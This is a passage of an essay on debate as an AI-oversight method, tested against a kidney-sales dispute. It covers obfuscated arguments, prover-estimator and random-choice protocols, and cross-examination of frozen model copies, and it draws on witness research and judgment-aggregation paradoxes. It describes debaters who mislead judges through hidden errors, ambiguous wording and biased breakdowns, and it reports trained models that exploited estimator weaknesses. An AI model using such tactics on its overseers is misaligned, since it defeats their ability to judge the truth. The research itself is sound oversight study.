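Exactly one of these two claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Since nobody knows whether A is true, nobody knows which claim to attack. The debater can then bring in another uncertain proposition, B, and replace the first claim with "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A is true". He can split the second claim the same way, which leaves four claims, each with a one-in-four chance of being the only false one. After d rounds of splitting there are 2ᵈ claims, and still only one is false.

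A long honest argument looks to a judge much like one with a hidden error, because in both cases one debater says that every step is sound and the other says that there must be an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano had honest debaters lay out full arguments for two physics answers. The arguments had reached about 30 claims with less than half filled in. A judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

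In the kidney debate, such an argument would most likely appear in a forecast. An economist might predict that a public buyer would end the waiting list within eight years, based on forty assumptions about prices, consent rates and dialysis costs. Her opponent may have seen many such forecasts fail and be right to doubt this one, even if he can't name the faulty assumption. But he could raise the same doubt about a good forecast. Rules that require him to choose one assumption to dispute favour the economist whether or not her forecast is sound.

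The evidence for the problem is informal. Barnes told a commenter that they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. Another commenter asked why debaters could not each write out a full argument beforehand for the other to quote. Barnes replied that this works if the argument is short enough to write down. Most moral arguments between people are that short, so obfuscation is a greater danger with technical forecasts and with machine debaters, which can produce thousands of steps.

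### Letting the opponent give odds

One fix, proposed in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), is to have the opponent estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of requiring them to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and the estimator, Bob, assigns each one a probability. Alice then picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. That sub-claim becomes the topic of the next round, and a human judges the last round.

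To see why this helps, suppose that Alice gives ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can consistently say that her conclusion is false because exactly one of the ten is wrong, and that each is 90 per cent likely to be true. Alice then has to find a figure that she can predict is too high or too low. If the judge rules on the sub-claim she picks, her score is the difference between Bob's figure and the truth (1 if the sub-claim is true, 0 if it is false), counted as a gain if she named the right direction and a loss if she didn't. If she picks a sub-claim at random and calls 90 per cent too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing.

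Alice can also score in each earlier round if Bob's new estimates do not fit his previous estimate and she correctly said whether it was too high or too low. The points increase each round, so if Bob lies at first and tells the truth later, he loses more when Alice catches him than he gained by lying.

The guarantees depend on how sensitive Alice's conclusion is to errors in her sub-claims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls an argument ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the probability of each sub-claim can change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε. Its example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies find it effective, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs ten claims to all be true, ρ is 10.

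They prove two results for a debate with d levels:

- If Alice is honest, has a ρ-stable argument and knows the answer to every sub-claim, her expected score is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can limit her average score to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error.

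Alice therefore does best by answering as many questions correctly as she can. Unlike the first result, the second does not require a stable argument, so Alice can't gain on average by obfuscating. Under the first result, she loses if the only arguments she can find for a true conclusion are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the main proof.

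The results hold on average over many questions, so they don't guarantee the right verdict in any single debate. They also assume that Bob knows what Alice knows. Irving told a commenter that if Alice is a stronger model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob cannot defend against. The proof doesn't cover debates where one advocate is more skilled than the other, which is when moral debates most need protection.

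Barnes admired the mathematics but wrote in the same discussion that the protocol did not solve her original examples. She pointed out that it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. She had also become less sure that her method of obfuscation works for every proposition. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

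Brown-Cohen and Irving also expect debaters to find stable arguments through independent evidence. They prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but the judge must be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. This can be difficult in a moral debate. An opponent of kidney sales might offer five objections that all depend on the conviction that the body is not a commodity, so a judge who rejects that conviction has reason to reject all five.

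### Choosing the claim by lot

Four of the same researchers published a simpler fix in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice states which of her sub-claims are true and which are false. Bob checks whether her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, and if it is, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random for the next round. A human judges the sub-claim that remains at the end, and Alice loses if her answer about it was wrong.

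The example is again a majority of published papers. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 support her conclusion. If fewer than 50 do, at least 17 of the 66 are not what she says they are, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of them at random. If she claims only 50, a single bad paper would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under these rules, he can instead object that her majority is too thin.

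For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. Any group of sub-claims that would overturn the conclusion if Alice's answers to all of them were wrong must have a total weight of at least 1. Bob makes the sum of all the weights as small as he can. This minimum is called the fractional block sensitivity of the argument, and it equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable. Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form such a group, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

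Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false conclusion is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, that is one in 64, so about 190 debates on the same question would catch Alice with 95 per cent probability. By comparison, if every claim has 99 sub-claims, checking all of them down to the third level would take almost a million verdicts.

This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds in the worst case, for each individual question rather than on average, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other one does. Bob has to work out how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims and then draw lots. He doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false, or even much about the subject. If the protocol works as intended, a talented speaker or critic therefore has hardly any advantage over an untalented one.

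The proof does not guard against Alice's skill with words, because it assumes that the judge's answer to the final claim is correct. If she words that claim so that the judge accepts it when he should not, she still counts as honest under the proof. Everyone must also agree beforehand on how the sub-claims combine, for instance by majority. In a dispute about kidney sales, the two sides may disagree about how to combine them.

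Li and colleagues also prove that no rules of this kind can do much better. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any procedure that gives the right answer with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human verdicts. In the example above, 95 per cent reliability requires at least 58 verdicts. If a conclusion rests on ten necessary claims, each of those on ten more, and each of those on another ten, there are 1,000 final claims, and the same reliability requires at least 900 verdicts. The result assumes that the final claims are all different and that asking people is the only way to learn how they would judge a claim.

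Many moral arguments are too short to have this problem. "Buying kidneys exploits the sellers, exploitation is wrong, and the law should forbid wrongs of this kind" has only three steps, so a judge can check them all. The bound matters more for arguments so long that a judge can check only some of their steps.

### A first test with trained models

Few experiments have tested these repairs. Guan and Hou (2026) describe *When Debate Fails* as the first study to train language models in prover-estimator debate from start to finish. The prover and the estimator were both copies of a small model with about one billion parameters. They debated whether a given answer to a reading-comprehension question was correct, and larger models judged the final claims.

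The estimator was trained to match the larger models' verdicts on sub-claims, and the prover was trained to find claims that the estimator had misjudged and to reach correct answers. According to Guan and Hou, the training consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative debates. Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may be unable to teach models strategies that are optimal in theory.

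This result doesn't yet justify giving up on the protocol. A model this small can have trouble following the rules. When Guan and Hou ran debates without training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, and the scoring counted this as a perfect estimate. They say scale alone doesn't explain the result, but a study of one small model can't establish that. The theory also requires training the estimator to beat the prover, whereas they trained it on verdicts about individual sub-claims. Nobody could supply such verdicts for a disputed moral premise.

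Brown-Cohen et al. and Li et al. offer proofs but no experiments. There seems to be no published test of either protocol with human judges. Irving wrote in 2025 that most studies since the original debate paper had been too small to detect obfuscated arguments, and that he hoped for more experiments with people.

### Who writes the breakdown

In all these formats, a debater chooses how to divide up the argument, and much of the persuasive skill can go into that choice. An advocate of kidney sales might ask whether patients are dying for lack of kidneys, whether payment would increase the supply, and whether sellers would consent. An opponent might ask whether only poor people would sell, whether poverty puts them under pressure, and whether the state should profit from that pressure. A judge could answer yes to all six questions and still lean towards the debater whose questions she saw first.

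The advocate's breakdown also omits Rippon's argument that a legal market harms even people who refuse to sell. None of her three claims is false, so an opponent who can only dispute them one by one has nothing to object to. Ought's judges missed this kind of gap in eight trees, and the dishonest physicists at OpenAI had used true claims in a misleading framework before any rules about sub-claims existed. Breaking up an argument makes it harder to gloss over a false statement, but it doesn't help a judge notice what the argument leaves out.

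The debater who writes the sub-claims can also word them to exploit a judge's bias. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, the commenter Charlie Steiner imagined judges who find cheerful claims more probable than gloomy ones. Alice writes the sub-claims and picks the one to pursue, so she can phrase them to suit this bias. Bob must then either disagree with the judge or contradict his own earlier estimates, and he loses points either way. Irving agreed that a systematic bias could defeat the method and called it a big issue.

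The OpenAI rules partly offset this advantage because both debaters present their arguments at the same time. A researcher could measure the remaining advantage with a skill-swap test, in which a gifted writer breaks down first one side's case and then the other's while the opponent's case stays the same. Designers can also let debaters object that a breakdown is misleading or incomplete, as Barnes and Christiano did with their extra question in each round. But to decide whether three questions about patients, supply and consent cover everything that matters about selling a kidney, the judge has to think about the whole issue again, and eloquent debaters can again use their skill to sway the judge.

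## Cross-examination

A debater who has only a few words for a claim can rarely say exactly what it means. In their physics debates, Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters exploited this by making an ambiguous claim, X, and saying that it implied their conclusion, Y. One reading of X was true but did not imply Y, and another implied Y but was false. The dishonest debater defended the true reading when the honest debater disputed X, then switched to the false one when the honest debater disputed the step from X to Y. The team compared this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged.

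The simplest example is about counting primes. A debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He says there are three primes "between" 0 and 5 and two "between" 5 and 10. Both statements are true if "between" includes the end points, but then he has counted 5 twice, so the total does not follow. If the second range starts just above 5, the total follows, but that range contains only one prime.

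Most judges could spot this trick with primes, but not in a less familiar subject. In one physics debate, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floated in a tub. The dishonest debater said that when the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and displace more water, so the tub would overflow. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the ice and air together do not, and "the iceberg" could mean either. The honest debater could ask what the opponent meant or explain the switch to the judge, but neither worked reliably in so few characters. Judges also couldn't vote against every ambiguous debater, because honest debaters were ambiguous too.

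In the kidney debate, the two meanings of "exploitation" allow the same switch. An opponent of the Erin and Harris scheme might say that it would exploit sellers and that the state should forbid exploitation. When the advocate doubts that the scheme exploits anyone, the opponent replies that people who sell kidneys usually get far less than they should. When he says that the remedy is a higher price, not a ban, she replies that exploitation means using a person as a source of spare parts. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but she has used a different meaning to defend each step, perhaps without noticing.

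### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

The team's remedy was a form of cross-examination that only software can carry out exactly. A debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters. A copy of the opponent, restored to the moment just after it wrote that text, answers within the same limit. The copy cannot see the rest of the debate or communicate with other copies. The debater can then show the judge the question and answer instead of an argument.

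The copy has to choose a meaning before it knows which step the questioner will attack. In the debate about primes, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, so she disputes the claim that this range contains two primes. If the copy had included 5, she would have disputed the total instead. If different copies give different answers, she can quote two that contradict each other. If they evade the question, she can quote that too, making it harder for the opponent to rely on the word later. The team thought that a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

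In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle a larger class of questions. Irving and colleagues' result for ideal debaters covered PSPACE, the problems that need only a limited amount of memory, and Barnes and colleagues claim that the rule extends it to NEXP. For a question in NEXP, a "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer could check in exponential time. NEXP includes all of PSPACE and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

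For example, suppose a short program lists the borders between 2ⁿ countries. A debater says that three colours are enough to colour the map so that no two neighbours share a colour. He can't write out the colouring because it is too long for anyone to read. If his opponent asks him about a few countries, he can invent their colours one by one, making each fit the last. Separate copies of him can't do this, because she can ask one copy for a country's colour and another for its neighbour's, and neither knows what she asked the other. If no proper colouring exists, any complete colouring he has in mind contains two neighbours with the same colour, and she asks about those. If he has none in mind, copies asked about the same country will sometimes disagree. The judge then needs to read only two short answers.

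However, she has to know which two of the 2ⁿ countries to ask about. The team assumed she would, because both debaters are copies of one model and so know the same things. She can predict his answer or, if he has no fixed answer, how often he will give each one. This is a strong assumption even for copies, since copies assigned opposite sides may each spend their time thinking about their own case. Human advocates can't predict each other nearly as well.

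The team also worried about training models under this rule. A debater does best if its own copies can predict its answers but its opponent, which is also a copy, can't. The team compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, in which partners must make the same move but can't agree on it in secret. They thought the game had no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, so models trained on it might behave erratically.

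The only practical evidence the team gave was their own impression that cross-examination helped and was promising in several examples. They did not report a controlled comparison of debates with and without the rule.

Since nobody can copy a person, they also suggested two versions for human debaters. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the round she asked about. Her opponent confirms what he meant, and they replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep going back forever.

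In the second version, which the team had not tested, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, his partner comes back, reads the debate only up to the disputed passage and answers the same question. Alice's partner then sees both answers and tries to identify the one Bob's partner gave. If she succeeds, her team wins the whole debate. A commenter on the write-up pointed out that a team with less than a 50% chance of winning should always make this challenge, because a blind guess succeeds half the time. Another noted that a sufficiently obscure question could make even honest partners disagree. Moral questions often do this even when they aren't obscure. Two sincere opponents of kidney sales may well disagree about whether a seller paid a million dollars was still exploited.

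### When the answers are about principles

The rules let a debater put the same question to about ten copies of an opponent and choose which answer to show. This makes it easy to catch an opponent who has no fixed meaning in mind. If a debater gives each of two answers half the time, all ten copies will agree only about once in 500 attempts. But the questioner can also pick out a rare slip. If an honest debater gives her usual answer 90 per cent of the time, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten copies will say something else. A judge who sees only that answer can't tell her from a debater who was equivocating.

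An honest physicist should hardly ever slip, because she knows what she meant by "the iceberg", but an honest person in a moral debate may not have decided what she means. Suppose the advocate asks ten copies of his opponent whether a scheme that paid a million dollars for a kidney would still exploit the seller. Seven say yes and three say no. The opponent may be acting in bad faith, keeping both meanings open so that she can use whichever is convenient. Or she may be sure that paying a desperate person too little is exploitation, but never have decided whether paying one a fortune is.

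Learning can't explain disagreement among the ten copies, because they have all heard the same arguments. It could explain why all ten say yes but the debater says no two rounds later, after a good reply from her opponent. People hope moral debate will lead them to change their minds for good reasons, and a judge who punishes every change will teach debaters never to concede anything.

Designers could address some of this with simple rules. They could require the questioner to show how many copies gave each answer and which point in the debate each copy comes from. They could also let the debater openly withdraw her earlier principle and continue with the new one. The replay rule for human debaters already comes close to this, since a debater who changes her answer is asked to settle on one meaning and is not assumed to have lied.

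Consistent answers are also weak evidence that a moral view is right. Someone who believes that consent makes any sale permissible can answer every hard case in the same way, even that of a father who wants to sell both kidneys and die so that his children can have the money. Someone who cares about consent, price, desperation and responsibility for the seller's poverty will hesitate over some combinations of these. If judges only count contradictions, the first view will do better because it is simpler.

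A skilled questioner would therefore ask the first debater about the father, even though she expects no contradiction. She hopes the judge will find the answer unacceptable and reject the principle. Moral philosophers often test principles this way. The test is only as reliable as the judge's reaction to the case, which may be a response to a real flaw in the principle or may only be squeamishness.

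Cross-examination also settles less in a moral debate than in one about primes. In the prime debate, once a debater has said what "between" means, the judge can check which of his steps is false. Once the opponent of kidney sales defines "exploitation" as using a person as a source of parts, she can no longer rely on evidence about low prices, but the judge still has to decide whether a well-paid seller has been used in this way and whether that would justify a ban. Even if both sides agree to stop using the word "exploitation", the legislature still has to decide whether to permit the scheme.

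### What questioning does to witnesses

Courts have used cross-examination for far longer than AI researchers have. Lawyers often describe it as the best means of discovering the truth, and many believe it poses no problem for a truthful witness. *Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews the research on child witnesses and gives reasons to doubt this. In transcripts of sexual abuse cases with complainants aged 5 to 13, 75 per cent of the children changed at least one part of their testimony under cross-examination. Many of the changes followed a leading question that challenged the child's credibility. But the transcripts don't show whether the children's original testimony was correct.

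Zajac and Hayne (2003) ran an experiment in which they knew what had happened. They took children aged 5 and 6 on a surprise visit to a police station, where the children had their photographs and fingerprints taken, among other activities. The researchers gave half the children misleading information about the visit. Six weeks later, an interviewer had each child describe the visit and then asked four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of their interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. She asked leading and confusing questions, then gave the child a reason to doubt the answer, such as that somebody had told the child to say it. Many of these reasons came from real court transcripts.

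Eighty-five per cent of the children changed at least one answer, and they were as likely to change a correct answer as an incorrect one. Even among children who had not received misleading information, accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the fall, because accuracy also dropped in a later experiment when the cross-examination came only a few days after the first interview. Children aged 9 and 10 did somewhat better. They were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but still changed 40 per cent of the right ones.

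Adults also change their answers under cross-examination. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed people a video of a crime and then exposed half of them to false details through a conversation with another participant. Everyone gave a first statement. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined them using ordinary courtroom techniques, knowing that the client would benefit if they changed their account on four particular points. 73 per cent changed their answer on at least one of the four points and 14 per cent on three, though nobody changed all four. They altered both correct and incorrect answers, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26 per cent. After the cross-examination, the people who had heard no false details were no more accurate than those who had.

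Cross-examination is supposed to expose deliberate lies, which neither experiment involved. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, researchers coached some children to accuse someone of a misdeed they had not seen, and others to deny one they had seen. A third group saw the misdeed and received no coaching. In a first interview, most of the coached children lied as instructed. In a second, cross-examination drew more true reports from the children who had lied than repeating the original questions did. But it also led children in the third group to take back true accusations, and made children less accurate about neutral events.

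Pressure made the lying children more truthful and the truthful children less so, which is discouraging for a rule meant to help the honest side. Someone who heard only that a child had changed her story would learn little from it. However, these experiments measured what witnesses said, not what a jury concluded. A jury might notice that a child was only giving in, and allow for this.

Some kinds of question also seem to do more harm than others. In later online experiments with adults, questions containing one or two negatives ("Is it not right that the lockers were not blue?") sometimes made witnesses less accurate, but leading questions did not and sometimes helped. Witnesses who had been good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones were more likely to become more accurate under cross-examination. Children often can't tell whether they have understood a question. In an experiment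 that Zajac and colleagues describe, children who thought they had understood a question in complicated legal language were right only 54 per cent of the time.

A debater is in a stronger position than a child in a witness box because she chose her claims, has prepared to defend them and can argue back. A questioner also can't wear down frozen copies by repetition, because each answers in writing without remembering earlier attempts. But 200 characters is enough for a leading question, and Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) note in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that language models tend to reinforce the opinions they think the other person holds.

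In the experiments on witnesses, researchers could also check each changed answer against a video or a visit. But if a debater gives up her view of the million-dollar kidney after three clever questions, no record can show whether she corrected a mistake or abandoned a sound judgement.

### Questions from the judge

The judge can also ask the questions. Michael and colleagues allowed this in 154 debates about science-fiction stories, mostly between members of a university debating team. The debaters had read the story but the judge had not, and they could show short excerpts that software had certified as genuine. After each round, the judge could question either debater, then end the debate or accept a small penalty to continue. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of the debates, compared with 74 per cent of 96 consultancies.

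Judges could ask questions in every debate, so these figures don't show how much the questions contributed. Two earlier experiments with similar reading questions, in which judges couldn't ask anything, found no significant benefit from debate. Michael and colleagues suspected that questioning was one reason for the difference. But they also let debates run longer and didn't let judges read the story, which judges in the earlier experiments could skim for 90 seconds.

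*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debates with and without questions from the judge. The debaters were language models arguing about stories. Human judges either read a finished three-round debate or could comment and ask questions between rounds. They were equally accurate in both versions, which surprised the researchers, who had expected people to use their questions to clear up whatever they were most unsure about. When language models did both the questioning and the judging, accuracy was lower than in debates without questions.

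The human result does not rule out a modest effect. The main test had 953 judgements across four conditions, or roughly 240 per condition, which is too few to reliably detect a gain or loss of five percentage points.

The errors in consultancies help to explain why a judge's questions might add so little. When judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment believed a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer, it was usually because they had failed to get the important evidence out of him. This failure contributed to 74 per cent of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, and to 52 per cent in Michael and colleagues' experiment. If a judge asks for contrary evidence and gets none, she can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. An opposing debater who has read the story can quote the missing passage. In these experiments, then, having someone who knew the story argue the other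 side seems to have mattered more than letting the judge ask questions.

A judge may be better placed to ask useful questions in a moral debate than in a debate about a story she can't read. She can ask whether a million-dollar payment would still exploit the seller, and she may think of a hard case that both debaters would prefer to avoid. So the lack of any gain from judges' questions in reading-comprehension debates doesn't show that such questions are useless in moral debates.

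But debaters also learn from the judge's questions what worries her. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the debaters could also see the probability she currently gave each answer. In a debate about a story, this helps an honest debater find the passage that will resolve her doubt. But if a judge keeps asking about desperate parents in a debate about kidney sales, both sides learn which of her sympathies to appeal to, and the more gifted speaker will do that better. Michael and colleagues caution that debate may work differently on ethical and political issues, and that their judges started without strong opinions.

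### Choosing questions and resisting them

Trial lawyers learn to control witnesses through their questions. Zajac and colleagues report that lawyers are advised that open questions, such as asking a witness to tell everything that happened, are disastrous in cross-examination because the answer might help the other side. Legal textbooks recommend taking one's own witnesses through events in order but approaching the other side's witnesses indirectly. Lawyers often jump from topic to topic so that a witness can't see where the questions are leading. A debater with this training could make a sincere opponent look confused, and the judge might then think the opponent's case is weak.

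It is hard to find a question that will expose a contradiction, even when the questioner isn't trying to confuse anyone. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that writes yes-or-no questions to test whether a language model's explanation is consistent. In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction while a Sikh guest hands out flyers. When asked who was giving, the model named the Sikh guest, although it had written in its explanation that the Jewish guest was giving items. The program then asked whether donating items implies giving them.

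The best version of the program earned top marks from at least two of three human evaluators for 45 per cent of its attempts, and produced no usable question in 30 per cent. When the researchers simply asked a language model to write the questions, 38 per cent earned top marks and another 45 per cent were sensible yes-or-no questions that could not have revealed a contradiction. The test used only 20 starting questions, and the evaluators rated how good each follow-up was, not whether it exposed a contradiction in the model's answers. The figures are still some evidence that a debater who can pick the right question has a considerable advantage over one who can't.

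The program also tended to write better questions when the explanation had more sentences, probably because there was more to question. A debater who expects cross-examination therefore has a reason to say as little as possible. She can make one broad claim about human dignity, decline to explain it, and answer every hard case with "it depends on the circumstances." A judge could fairly treat that answer as evasion in a debate about an iceberg, but many moral questions do depend on the circumstances, so an honest debater may need to say the same thing. The judge would have to ask which circumstances matter and why, but a well-prepared debater will have a plausible list ready.

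Using the same model for both sides, as Irving and colleagues proposed, would make the debaters equally good at asking and answering questions, but one position could still be harder to defend under cross-examination. The debater who relies only on consent has one principle to defend, while her opponent may have to explain how four considerations fit together in answers limited to 200 characters each.

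Researchers could test how much skill at questioning and answering affects verdicts by changing which side has the expert. They would keep the opening speeches fixed and assign an expert questioner first to the side for kidney sales and then to the side against. They would then do the same with an expert at answering. If having the expert swayed verdicts as much as having the more eloquent speaker does in a debate without questions, cross-examination would have shifted the advantage from eloquent speakers to skilled questioners and answerers without reducing it.

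Organisers could limit the questioner's advantage by putting the same list of hard cases to both debaters. Someone with no stake in the outcome would write the list beforehand, so neither debater could choose only the cases that embarrass the other. But whoever writes the list would have to decide whether to include the father who wants to sell both kidneys, the patient who will die without a transplant, or both, and that choice could sway the judge before either debater had answered.

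## Whether a moral verdict can be rebuilt from its parts

After the judges have ruled on every sub-claim, someone still has to combine the rulings into a verdict. This takes more than simple logic, because a panel can accept every premise of an argument and still reject its conclusion, even when none of its members has reasoned badly.

Suppose three judges have to decide whether the law should ban kidney sales. They agree that it should if and only if sellers end up worse off and the state may stop adults from harming themselves in this way. Judge 1 thinks both are true. Judge 2 thinks that sellers end up worse off, but that the state may not stop them. Judge 3 thinks that the state may prevent such harm, but that sellers don't suffer any.

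| | Do sellers end up worse off? (P) | May the state prevent such self-harm? (Q) | Should the law ban sales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel supports the ban if it votes on the premises and derives its verdict from them, but opposes the ban if it votes on it directly. The judges have heard the same speeches and hold the same views either way, so the voting rule determines the verdict.

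The legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser named this pattern the doctrinal paradox in 1992, according to *The doctrinal paradox* (2018). *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) gives a U.S. Supreme Court example, *Arizona v. Fulminante*, in which legal doctrine called for revising a trial if the defendant's confession was coerced and had affected the outcome. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) quote Kornhauser and his colleague Sager as admitting that they had "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" in such cases.

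Nobody seems to know how often the paradox occurs, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) says it is unclear whether it matters much in practice. If each judge were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on P and Q, the paradox would arise about 9 per cent of the time in a panel of three and about 25 per cent of the time in a very large panel. Real judges' views are not random, so these figures show only that the paradox need not be rare.

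### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

The trouble is not peculiar to majority voting, as List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved. They set three conditions for any rule that turns the judges' views into a collective view:

- The rule works for every possible combination of views, as long as each judge's own views are coherent.
- It counts all judges equally.
- It treats all statements alike. Whether the panel accepts a statement depends only on which judges accept it, and the standard is the same for every statement.

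They also require the panel to accept each statement or its negation, but never both, and to accept whatever follows logically from what it has accepted. No rule can meet all these requirements.

The kidney panel shows why. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". Under a rule that treats all judges alike and all statements alike, the panel must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected "not both P and Q", so it must accept both P and Q, but it has already rejected P.

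So a panel has to give something up. It could let one judge decide or demand a larger majority. List and Pettit show that a panel avoids contradictions if it accepts a statement only when more than (k − 1)/k of the judges do, where k is the number of statements. With P, Q and "both", k is 3, so three judges would have to be unanimous, and in this case they would settle none of them.

The panel could also hope that debate brings its members closer together. Suppose the judges can be lined up so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Majority voting then gives a coherent result, which matches the middle judge's view if the number of judges is odd. Some advocates of public deliberation expect discussion to produce this kind of alignment, but a gifted speaker who persuaded everyone would produce it too.

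A group that votes on the premises no longer treats all statements equally, because it settles some first and derives the rest from them. List and Pettit point out that no statement is inherently a premise. A judge may be surer that adults should be free to sell a kidney than of any general claim about the state's powers, and reject Q for that reason. A protocol that makes her vote on Q as a premise favours people who reason from general claims to particular cases.

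### Who gains from a vote on each premise

To win a direct vote, the debater who wants the ban must convince two judges of her whole case. If the panel votes on premises, she can convince one pair of judges of P and a different pair of Q.

An advocate can win a verdict that every voter opposes by having its premises voted on separately. In List and Pettit's example, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should make this trade if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one, so each premise passes by two votes to one, although all three workers oppose the purchase.

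Dividing a case can also defeat it. Suppose the judges agree that a ban is justified if sales either harm sellers or put pressure on people who refuse to sell. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. Each ground loses two to one, even though two of the three judges support the ban. A debater who understands this will split up an argument that needs all of its steps, and keep together grounds that would each be enough. An opponent who doesn't notice may lose without having argued any point badly.

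Even so, Dietrich and List report an argument in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007) that voting on the premises is more likely to give the right answer under certain assumptions. Suppose both premises are true and each of three judges has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each one. The panel then reaches the right verdict 61 per cent of the time if it votes on the premises, and 49 per cent of the time if it votes on the ban. If only one premise is true, though, the vote on the ban does slightly better, at 89 per cent against 83.

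These calculations assume that the judges make their mistakes independently. In a debate they all hear the same speeches, so one eloquent debater can mislead all three about the same premise. The calculations also assume that each premise has a right answer, which a moral sceptic would accept for P but not for Q.

Judges can also misreport what they think. On a panel that votes on premises, Judge 2 can stop the ban by voting against P, although she believes it. P then fails by two votes to one, and the panel will find that sellers do not end up worse off, even though two of its three members think they do.

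Dietrich and List examine the same manoeuvre in a university committee that grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. Voting directly on tenure removes the temptation to vote falsely, since a member who opposes tenure can do no better than vote against it, but the committee then gives no collective reasons. They prove that, for statements linked in this way and under mild conditions, only a rule that lets a single member decide everything can produce a complete and consistent set of findings without ever rewarding a false vote.

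How much this matters depends on what the judges want. A judge who cares only about getting the premises right gains nothing by misreporting her views on them. But if all three care only about the outcome, Judges 2 and 3 do best by voting against both premises, and the ban fails just as it would in a direct vote. Voting on premises therefore won't make such a panel more responsive to reasons.

A single judge has no votes to combine, but she faces a related problem because she can accept each premise as more likely than not and still reasonably doubt the conclusion. If she is 70 per cent confident of P and 70 per cent confident of Q, and the two are independent, she should be only 49 per cent confident that both are true. A protocol that records only yes or no for each sub-claim loses these degrees of confidence.

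### Features that count for an act in one case and against it in another

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows what a premise contributes once the panel has accepted it, for example that sellers ending up worse off supports the ban. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that moral considerations have to work so regularly. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, sets out the holism of reasons, the doctrine that a feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason at all, or even a reason against it, in another.

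Dancy begins with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue, rather than a weak, outweighed reason to believe that it is red. Dancy thinks the same can happen with moral reasons. Wiping the sweat from a man's brow is considerate, and usually this counts in favour of doing it, but not when he is sweating because he is torturing somebody.

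Whether a high price for a kidney counts for or against a sales scheme may depend on the seller's finances. If she has savings, a higher price makes the exchange fairer, which favours the scheme. If she is about to lose her home, a critic might count the higher price against the scheme because a large sum is harder to refuse. A judge who reads only that the buyer would pay $50,000 can check whether this is true but can't tell which side it helps.

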